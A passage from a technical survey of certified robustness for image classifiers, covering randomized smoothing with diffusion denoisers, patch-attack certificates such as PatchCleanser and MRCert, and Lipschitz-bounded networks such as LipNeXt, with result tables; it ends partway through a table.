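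| Smoothed ViT-B/16 | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of σ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Cascade with fine-tuned denoiser | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

The cascade is much better than the single model with σ = 1. It still certifies far fewer images at a radius of 0.5 than the model with σ = 0.25, and it needs up to three votes per image.

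### Better classifiers for denoised images

Denoised images are blurrier than photographs, so a classifier trained only on photographs loses some accuracy on them. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier trained on noisy images instead. After denoising a copy, it makes 21 versions of that copy with fresh noise, smaller than the first round, averages the classifier's probabilities over them, and counts the result as one vote. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for this longer pipeline.

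Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, adapt the classifier to the denoised images. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes several denoised copies of each training image and trains on those that the classifier still labels correctly. This excludes most copies in which denoising has changed what the image shows. FT-CADIS also trains on adversarial perturbations of the copies, but only if the classifier labels every copy of an image correctly. When Jang and colleagues removed this condition on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 11.2%, close to chance. FT-CADIS trains only 0.9 million parameters added to a ViT-B/16 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

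The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, no denoiser | ResNet-50 | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| Diffusion denoising | ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 8.0% |
| Training on noise, no denoiser | BEiT-Large | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
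| Diffusion denoising | BEiT-Large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT-Large | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| FT-CADIS | ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | not reported |

In the first four rows, diffusion denoising does about as well as training on noise at small radii and worse at large ones, with either classifier. Most of the 14-point improvement with which Carlini and colleagues set the record therefore comes from BEiT-Large, which is far larger than the ResNet-50s in earlier work and was trained on more data. Diffusion denoising helps by removing the need to retrain the classifier.

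DiffSmooth has the highest certified accuracy in the table up to a radius of 1.5. Jang and colleagues say FT-CADIS beats all existing methods at every radius, but their comparison leaves out DiffSmooth. FT-CADIS leads only at a radius of 2.0, by 1.8 points. The two studies certified 1,000 and 500 images, so a gap this small could easily be chance. FT-CADIS comes close to DiffSmooth with a classifier less than a third the size of BEiT-Large.

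DiffSmooth also performs well as a single deployed model. With σ = 0.5 and second-round noise of 0.25, it labels 79.2% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 71.8% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0 and 52.8% at 1.5. Choosing the noise level separately for each radius up to 1.5 adds little, except at 0.5.

### The cost of a certificate

Zhang and colleagues timed DiffSmooth with a ResNet-50 on one RTX A6000 GPU. Denoising 10,000 copies of one image took 553 seconds, and classifying them once took 11. The full method, with 21 versions of each copy, took 776 seconds, or about 13 minutes per image.

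Since denoising takes most of the time, they also tried 2,000 denoised copies with five versions of each, which keeps the number of classifier predictions at 10,000. With BEiT-Large, certified accuracy was 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at radius 1.0, still better than plain diffusion denoising with five times as many denoised copies. With only 2,000 votes, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 1 falls from 3.2 to 2.7.

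Smoothing without a diffusion model is faster. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that a standard vote of 100,000 noisy copies takes 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. Betting CS (Voracek, 2024) needs fewer samples because it uses tighter confidence bounds. It took 24.9 seconds and certified 45.6% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 45.4% for the standard vote. It still samples real noisy copies, so its speed does not weaken the guarantee.

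Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, takes 10.8 seconds because it avoids the noisy copies. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses a linear approximation of the network near that image to estimate how the logits would vary under noise. It converts this estimate into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. It then draws the 100,000 votes from that distribution and puts the resulting p into the usual formula.

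The speed is impressive, but it is doubtful whether the results are valid certificates. The confidence bound accounts for the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the logits vary little, but this does not bound the error of the linear approximation. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also requires the same base classifier at the original and the attacked image, but the linear approximation changes from image to image.

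The measurements in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing support this concern. At σ = 0.5, for ImageNet classifiers trained without noise, the standard vote gave the correct label with a certified radius above zero for only 0.4% of images, while the paper reports 67.0% for its new method. If both figures refer to the same network, the new method certifies a majority for the correct label on most of the images where the actual vote has none.

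### Certificates from differential privacy

PixelDP, an older method, also adds noise, but its proof uses differential privacy. A random procedure is differentially private if a small change to its input can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most eᵃ and add at most c. The constants a and c set the strength of the guarantee. In PixelDP, the small change is an attack of length up to L.

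Suppose that the predicted class has an average probability of p and its closest rival q. After the attack, the first is at least e⁻ᵃ(p − c) and the second at most eᵃq + c. The prediction therefore survives if

p > e²ᵃ · q + (1 + eᵃ) · c

With a = 1 and c = 0.05, and with q no larger than 1 − p, this requires p to be above 0.903. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.54L provides this level of privacy. For the same noise and p, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 2.54L × 1.30 = 3.3L, so the radius from the privacy argument is less than a third as large.

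Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, adapt PixelDP to Transformers and acknowledge that smoothing at the input gives tighter ℓ2 certificates. They mainly study where to add the noise in a Transformer. They add it just after the patch embedding, the linear map that turns patches into vectors, and rescale this map so that a pixel change of length L moves its output by at most L. Attention has no such limit when its inputs are unbounded. When they instead added the noise after the first attention block, training cancelled its effect, so accuracy stayed the same at every noise level and they could not certify any predictions.

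PixelDP can use either Gaussian noise or Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In the Transformer, the Laplace version fell to chance accuracy even at the lowest noise level because it inherits a conservative rule, based on the ℓ1 norm, for rescaling the patch embedding. This rule shrank the output 123 times more than the Gaussian version's rule did and left the signal at about 4% of the noise.

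Yan and colleagues made the Laplace version trainable by switching to the Gaussian version's rule, but the usual proof for Laplace noise then no longer applied. A simple conversion between the norms would have required about 111 times as much noise. They instead used a privacy bound that does not depend on the number of values, so the Laplace noise needs a standard deviation only 1.47 times that of Gaussian noise. The repaired version is valid, but Gaussian noise is still better against ℓ2 attacks. They show the repair on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and report that the original failure also occurs on ImageNet.

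### Smoothing image–text models

Jeong and Shin's ViT came from CLIP, and Jang and colleagues' ViT was also trained on images and captions. Both models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so the results do not show how a zero-shot classifier would perform. The theorem would still apply to a zero-shot classifier, because CLIP with a fixed list of class names gives every image one label. The certificate would hold only for that list and for changes to the image. A model that answers in free text would first need a rule that maps its answers to a fixed set of labels. Otherwise, votes could split among different wordings of the same answer.

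A detector such as NegLabel also assigns each image a label, "known" or "unknown", so smoothing could certify either one, whereas GOOD and ProoD protect only unknown images. However, the denoiser could be a serious obstacle, because a diffusion model trained on ImageNet may redraw an unknown object as a familiar one. The vote would then label the image "known" with high confidence.

### What the vote guarantees

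The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to BEiT-Large itself. An operator who certifies a model by smoothing and then runs the base network alone has no guarantee. Each prediction in use needs its own majority vote over noisy copies of the input, although this vote can use fewer copies than certification does.

Smaller votes make it easier for an attacker within the certified radius to force the classifier to abstain. The theorem ensures that the right label keeps more than half of the probability within the radius, but the majority can become very thin. In the example with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.6 can reduce the right label's share to 53%. With only 100 noisy copies, that is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, so the classifier will usually refuse the image.

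This certificate is useful for an image that may already contain an attack, unlike the certified cap on a detector's confidence. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.0 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label. The guarantee depends on the confidence level of the vote, and it assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

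The radii are also small when measured in the ℓ∞ norm. On a 224×224 colour image, even the maximum ℓ2 radius of 3.2 at σ = 1 only covers arbitrary changes of up to about two grey levels per value, and the same radius covers even smaller changes on larger images. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 with a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would require a σ of about 1.9, almost twice the highest noise level in these experiments.

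### Brightness and rotation

Some harmless changes are far larger than any of these radii. Brightening every pixel by 0.1, for example, is an ℓ2 change of 39. Smoothing can certify such changes if the noise varies the brightness of the whole image instead of the individual pixels. Brightening an image by b and then by a random amount is the same as brightening it by a random amount centred on b, as long as no values are cut off at black or white. A brightness change therefore shifts the noisy copies along a single axis, and the theorem applies with b in place of δ. If the random brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies every brightness change up to 0.64. Rotation is harder because rotating a digital image requires interpolating new pixel values, so two rotations in a row do not exactly equal a single rotation by the total angle. A proof can instead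 use ordinary pixel noise, compute an ℓ2 certificate at many closely spaced angles, and show that the image changes by less than the certified radius between neighbouring angles.

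## Certificates against patch attacks for Vision Transformers

A printed sticker completely alters one part of a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. A 32×32-pixel square covers 2% of a 224×224 image, but replacing its 3,072 colour values can change the image by up to 55 in ℓ2 norm. That is about seventeen times the largest radius Carlini and colleagues could certify with Gaussian noise. Certificates against patch attacks therefore assume that the attacker can change only a limited region of the image, but by any amount.

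*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) sets out the usual threat model. The attacker knows the network and the defence in full, picks one square region anywhere in the image, and fills it with any pixel values. Here "patch" means the attacker's region. A ViT also cuts the image into squares, which are called tokens once the network has turned them into vectors.

ViTs are vulnerable to patch attacks. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers* that attack techniques developed for convolutional networks also work on ViTs, though how well they work depends strongly on how the ViT was pre-trained. Several defences without certificates seemed effective until researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

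### A vote over narrow strips

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi had introduced for convolutional networks. The classifier receives 224 copies of the image, each of which keeps one vertical strip 19 pixels wide and blacks out the rest. One strip starts at every pixel column, and strips that reach the right edge continue at the left. The classifier predicts a class for each copy, and the class predicted most often becomes the final output.

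A patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ strips of width b, where

Δ = m + b − 1

For a 32-pixel patch, Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. In the worst case, the attacker switches all 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 100. The prediction is certified if the lead exceeds 2Δ = 100. For example:

- With 150 votes for "dog", 40 for "cat" and 34 for other classes, the lead is 110. The worst attack leaves 100 votes for "dog" and 90 for "cat", so the certificate holds.
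- With 140 votes for "dog" and 45 for "cat", the lead is 95. An attack could leave 90 votes for "dog" and 95 for "cat", so there is no certificate.

The procedure counts every strip instead of sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty. The patch's height does not appear in the formula, so the certificate covers any change within a vertical band 32 pixels wide. Like the certificate from Gaussian smoothing, it works for an image that may already contain an attack, because undoing the attacker's change also changes only one patch-sized region.

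### Why a ViT suits narrow strips

The method depends on recognising an object from about 8% of the picture. This is hard for a convolutional network because its local filters pass over mostly black pixels, whereas attention can directly relate all the visible parts of the strip.

A ViT can also leave out the black regions. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three columns of tokens, so only 28 to 42 of the 196 tokens contain any of the picture. Salman and colleagues add the position vectors before dropping the all-black tokens, so the network still has the location of each remaining token. Accuracy hardly changes, and the network needs less computation because attention scales quadratically with the number of tokens and the other layers scale linearly.

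The table gives their ImageNet results. A patch of 2% is 32 pixels wide.

| Classifier and strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
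| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

ViT-S and ResNet-50 are of similar size, but the 13-point difference between them at 2% is partly due to the strip width, since 19 pixels is a bad width for the ResNet. When Salman and colleagues trained the ResNet on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, about 6 points below the best ViT-S. The difference in speed is more reliable. With every tenth strip, the smoothed ViT-B takes about five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50, which takes 0.67 seconds for the same batch.

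They also tried keeping a square of the image instead of a strip. With squares 75 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches about 22% of the copies, the same share as with strips, and each copy shows slightly more of the picture. Certified accuracy on ViT-B was still up to 5 points lower than with strips.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser hides a small part of the image instead of most of it. For a 32-pixel patch, it uses a 6 × 6 grid of overlapping square masks, each 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers all of it. The defence works with any classifier and proceeds as follows:

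1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add every mask in turn as a second mask, and classify the results. If they all agree with the first mask's prediction, return that label.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

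To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier gives the true label on the clean image under every pair of masks. The 36 masks give 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself, which is the same as applying that mask alone.

Suppose that a photograph of a dog passes all 666 checks, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M covers the patch. With M in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with M in place, so the classifier must label it "dog", whatever second mask is added. This rules out an error at each step:

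- The first round cannot agree on "cat", because the prediction with M is "dog".
- A minority prediction of "cat" cannot pass the second round, because adding M as the second mask gives "dog".
- If "dog" is in the minority, M's own prediction passes the second round, so the defence returns "dog". If "dog" is the majority label, the defence returns it in the third step unless another "dog" prediction has already passed.

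The proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows, and the patch need not be square as long as one mask covers it.

With a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and certified 62.1% of images against a 2% patch. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for a 1% patch and 59.0% for a 3% patch. These results are much better than with strips because two masks leave at least 84% of the picture visible. The defence took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster setting with fewer and larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. These times are for images processed one at a time, so they can't be compared with the batch times for the smoothed ViT.

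### Later methods

PatchCleanser is still a standard reference point. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several correct labels, calls it the state of the art for single-label images. Much of the later work changes how the classifier is trained or how fast the defense runs. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduced Greedy Cutout, which trains the classifier on worst-case masks instead of random ones. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets an operator balance certified and clean accuracy against speed.

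*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser certifies clean test images whose true label is known, but in use an image may arrive with a patch already on it. An operator could replace the unknown true label with the network's own prediction and check whether all 666 cases agree with it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a successfully attacked version of a certified image always fails this check. If the patch changes the network's unmasked prediction from "dog" to "cat", the mask that covers the patch restores "dog", so the predictions disagree.

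MRCert searches for a mask such that adding up to three more never changes the label. If it finds one, it returns that label with a certificate. It is guaranteed to do this for every version of a clean image with one patch added if the network's label for the clean image stays the same under any four masks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the attacked images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE did so for none.

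A vote over partial images can also certify an attacked image if the original lead is large enough. An attack can reduce the lead by 100 votes, and more than 100 must remain afterwards, so a smoothed ViT would need an original lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. Zhou and colleagues tested a newer voting method, VOT-CrossCert, and the table includes their results alongside those of the other methods. All figures are for ImageNet and a 2% patch. The last column gives the share of images that would keep a correct certificate after any one-patch attack.

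| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Impossible |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | Impossible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) | Not reported |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest number, but it is doubtful whether this is a certified accuracy. CertMask uses one round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that this rule returns the right label. Suppose the six masks that cover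 the patch all give "dog". An attacker who controls the other predictions can make one of them "dog" and the rest "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and the defence returns the majority label, "cat".

The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older defence that only has to detect a patch, not recover the label. The CertMask figure may therefore be for detection, the easier task. CertMask's claim to be faster is also questionable, since its formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting, more than PatchCleanser's 666 cases.

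### The cost in clean accuracy

PatchCleanser lowers the ViT's clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 84.8% to 83.9%. The smoothed ViT-B loses about 12 points with 19-pixel strips and 9 with 37-pixel strips. Gaussian smoothing lowers BEiT-Large's accuracy by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and 29 at the highest. Gaussian smoothing has to add noise everywhere because an ℓ2 attacker may change every pixel, while a mask leaves most of the image intact. MRCert also certifies faster, taking about 2.4 seconds per image (34 hours on one GPU for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images), while smoothing with a diffusion model takes minutes per image.

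Masking does little harm only if the image contains enough evidence outside the mask. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser classified 96.1% of clean images correctly but certified only 4.8%. One mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training on images with random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks applied raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 93.7%.

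### What the defender has to assume

PatchCleanser's operator must choose a maximum patch size before building the masks. If the real patch is larger, it may not fit under any mask, and the guarantee no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer but lowers certified accuracy, which was 46.1% for 64-pixel patches and 20.5% for 112-pixel patches. The smoothed ViT is more flexible because the lead determines the largest patch the certificate covers. A lead of 110 votes with 19-pixel strips covers patches up to 36 pixels wide. Both limits are in pixels, so a sticker within the limit at a distance may exceed it as the camera approaches.

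Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image by combining masks of six shapes. On 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. For two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square. Covering two patches takes a pair of masks, so the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks.

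*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) uses a filter that suppresses suspicious regions and reports 46.3% accuracy under four simultaneous 1% patches. This is accuracy measured under attack, not certified accuracy.

None of these certificates applies to a small change spread over the whole image. Altering every pixel by one grey level affects all 224 strips, and no mask can cover it. A physical sticker may also break the assumption that changes stay within the patch, if it casts a shadow or if image compression alters pixels beyond its edge.

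## Billion-parameter networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Randomized smoothing certifies predictions against small changes to the whole image, but it needs thousands of predictions for each certificate. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one, and the certificate holds with certainty. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, applies this idea to image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

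### From a margin to a radius

Suppose that moving an image by an ℓ2 distance ε moves the vector of logits by at most ε. The network is then 1-Lipschitz. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the margin m between the two highest logits. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other by m/2 each, which moves the logit vector by

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network with Lipschitz constant L has a certified radius of m/(√2 · L), where m is the gap between its two highest logits. When L = 1, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the prediction.

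With L = 1, a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. That is more than 36/255 (0.14), the usual test radius for these networks. Certifying a radius of 1, which is common for smoothing, requires a margin of 1.41. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 grey levels, or every value in a 224×224 image by about a tenth of a level.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of length 0.07 to the image reduced the margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gave a certified radius of 0.24.

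### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

A network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Most activation functions, including ReLU, have a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. After 20 such alternating layers, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the true constant is still 1. Dividing every weight by 2 lowers the product to 1, but it also shrinks the network's output and margins by the same factor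 of 2²⁰.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, cause a similar problem. If the block computes g(x) and g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the usual bound for x + g(x) is 1 + K. For g(x) = −0.5x, this gives 1.5, although the true constant is 0.5. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) solved this by making g a single convolution without an activation function, so that the sum is one linear map whose constant can be estimated directly. The resulting network,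 LiResNet, gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

They also replaced the training loss, which had pushed away only the wrong class with the highest logit. When there are many classes, that class keeps changing during training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images during the first 100 epochs. The new loss, EMMA, raises every wrong logit by the amount an attacker could gain for it within a set radius, then applies the usual classification loss. LipNeXt also uses EMMA.

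### Training on the orthogonal manifold

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, and the sum is almost never orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies, including penalising departures from orthogonality, which only makes W approximately orthogonal. The most common remedy is to train unconstrained parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them whenever the network runs. BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), does this for most of its convolutions using Fourier transforms, so training takes a lot of computation.

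LipNeXt uses the third remedy, an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices. The set of these matrices is a curved surface, the orthogonal manifold. Hu and colleagues first remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface. They then turn the step into a rotation and multiply W by it:

W_new = W · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

Here exp(A) is the matrix power series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which gives a rotation for every A of this form. In two dimensions, if A has zeros on its diagonal and −θ and θ off it, exp(A) is the rotation by the angle θ.

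The full series takes a lot of computation for large matrices, but large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms are enough. For θ = 0.01, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches vectors by about one part in 800 million. Hu and colleagues keep more terms for larger steps.

Small errors still add up over many steps, so at the end of every epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. They also average out noise in the training path by periodically returning to an earlier W and applying only half of the rotation accumulated since. Without either of these measures, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to about 72.4%.

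### Shifts, absolute values and pooling

An image classifier also has to combine information from different positions. LipNeXt does this by moving features to neighbouring positions. In each block, one sixteenth of the features at every position move one step up, and equal shares move down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place. Features that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only reorders numbers and preserves every distance exactly. With a learned position map p, orthogonal matrices R and M, a bias b, the shift S and the activation σ, a block computes

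Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

R mixes the features before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so the shift can affect different combinations in each block.

Hu and colleagues justify using shifts with a theorem. It states that if a convolution on a single feature map with wrap-around edges preserves all distances, it must be a shift, possibly with its sign reversed. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails if the filter is as wide as the map. For example, on three positions in a circle, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves distances but is not a shift, with or without a sign change. The theorem holds for small filters on larger maps, and the certificate depends only on the fact that shifts preserve distances.

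Certified accuracy depends on how many features are shifted. On CIFAR-10, at 36/255, it was 53.6% with no shift, 73.2% with the default shift, and 67.4% with all features shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every feature erases information about where features came from.

LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps both −1 and −3 to 0, destroying distances that the margin depends on. The absolute value keeps these two inputs 2 apart, although it merges 1 and −1.

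In the last step before classification, LipNeXt reduces each feature to one number for the whole image by taking the ℓ2 norm over all positions, so values of 3 and 4 at two positions become 5. This operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Averaging would also satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but with 196 positions it would shrink every change by a factor of at least 14, leaving much smaller margins.

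### Why LipNeXt leaves out attention

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A simple case shows why. Suppose that a sequence consists of three numbers, 0, t and −t, and that attention weights each number by the softmax of its product with the first one. All products are 0, so the three weights are equal and the output at the first position is the average, 0. If the first number now rises slightly above 0, the weights shift towards t. The output changes at a rate of

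1/3 + 2t²/3

This is 1 for t = 1, about 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100. The rate has no upper limit because t has none.

In a Vision Transformer, the inputs to attention are bounded because pixel values have a fixed range and normalization layers rescale the vectors. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that for n vectors of bounded norm, the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most C√n, where C depends on the weights and the norm bound, and that for sequences of reasonable length the constant can grow this fast. For a ViT with 197 vectors, √n ≈ 14. Even if C were 1, multiplying the bounds for 12 attention layers would give about 6 × 10¹³, before counting any other layer.

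On real text, Castin and colleagues measured attention's Lipschitz constant growing more slowly than in the worst case, at a rate closer to n^(1/4) for n tokens, but a certificate has to cover the worst case. Normalization is also a problem. It divides by the spread of a vector's values, so its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as that spread approaches zero.

Researchers have tried to replace the problematic parts. Kim and colleagues proposed basing attention weights on the distance between vectors instead of their product. This version has a global Lipschitz constant, but its bound grows slightly faster than √n. *CertViT* (2023) puts this kind of attention into pre-trained ViTs and reports that simply forcing the constant down leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low. Hu, Zou and colleagues tested several Lipschitz versions of attention, and all performed much worse than LiResNet.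 *LipShiFT* (2025), like LipNeXt, replaces attention with shifts.

The most direct evidence of how much accuracy a Lipschitz bound sacrifices comes from language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained Transformers with 145 million parameters, constraining their weight matrices after every step. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, at which a margin of 100 would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶². The true constant of this matching model is probably far smaller, since its largest activation on a test batch was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary model, but certification requires a proven bound. The paper measures changes in a different norm from the one used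 for images, so its bound of 10 is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's bound of 1.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) is a theoretical study of the subject. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii, because a network trained for large margins gets more images wrong.

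| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean, 36/255 model | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, ε = 1 model | Certified at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
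| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At ε = 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but beats the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point. When neither network is trained with generated images, the lead is 3.6 points. At ε = 1, LipNeXt is 8.2 points ahead, but the only competitor is LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller. These comparisons don't show how much of the lead comes from the new design and how much from the increase in size.

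Smaller datasets allow a fairer comparison of the two designs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of images at a radius of 36/255, while a BRONet with 75 million certified 29.0%. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's lead was only 0.6 points at that radius but 3.4 points at 108/255. LipNeXt's design therefore helps somewhat even without extra parameters.

LipNeXt's main advantage is that it makes large networks practical to train. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt's orthogonal multiplications and shifts also remain stable in bfloat16, a fast, low-precision number format in which LiResNet's training sometimes overflowed.

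All these accuracies are low compared with those of ordinary classifiers and with smoothing, which certified 54.3% of images at radius 1 using BEiT-Large.

### Will larger networks close the gap?

Theory gives a reason to expect size to help. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite Bubeck and Sellke's result that a smooth decision boundary can require d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values. To test the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes, either widening the network or adding blocks. The table shows clean and certified accuracy at ε = 1.

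| Approximate parameters | Wider, with 32 blocks | Deeper, with width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
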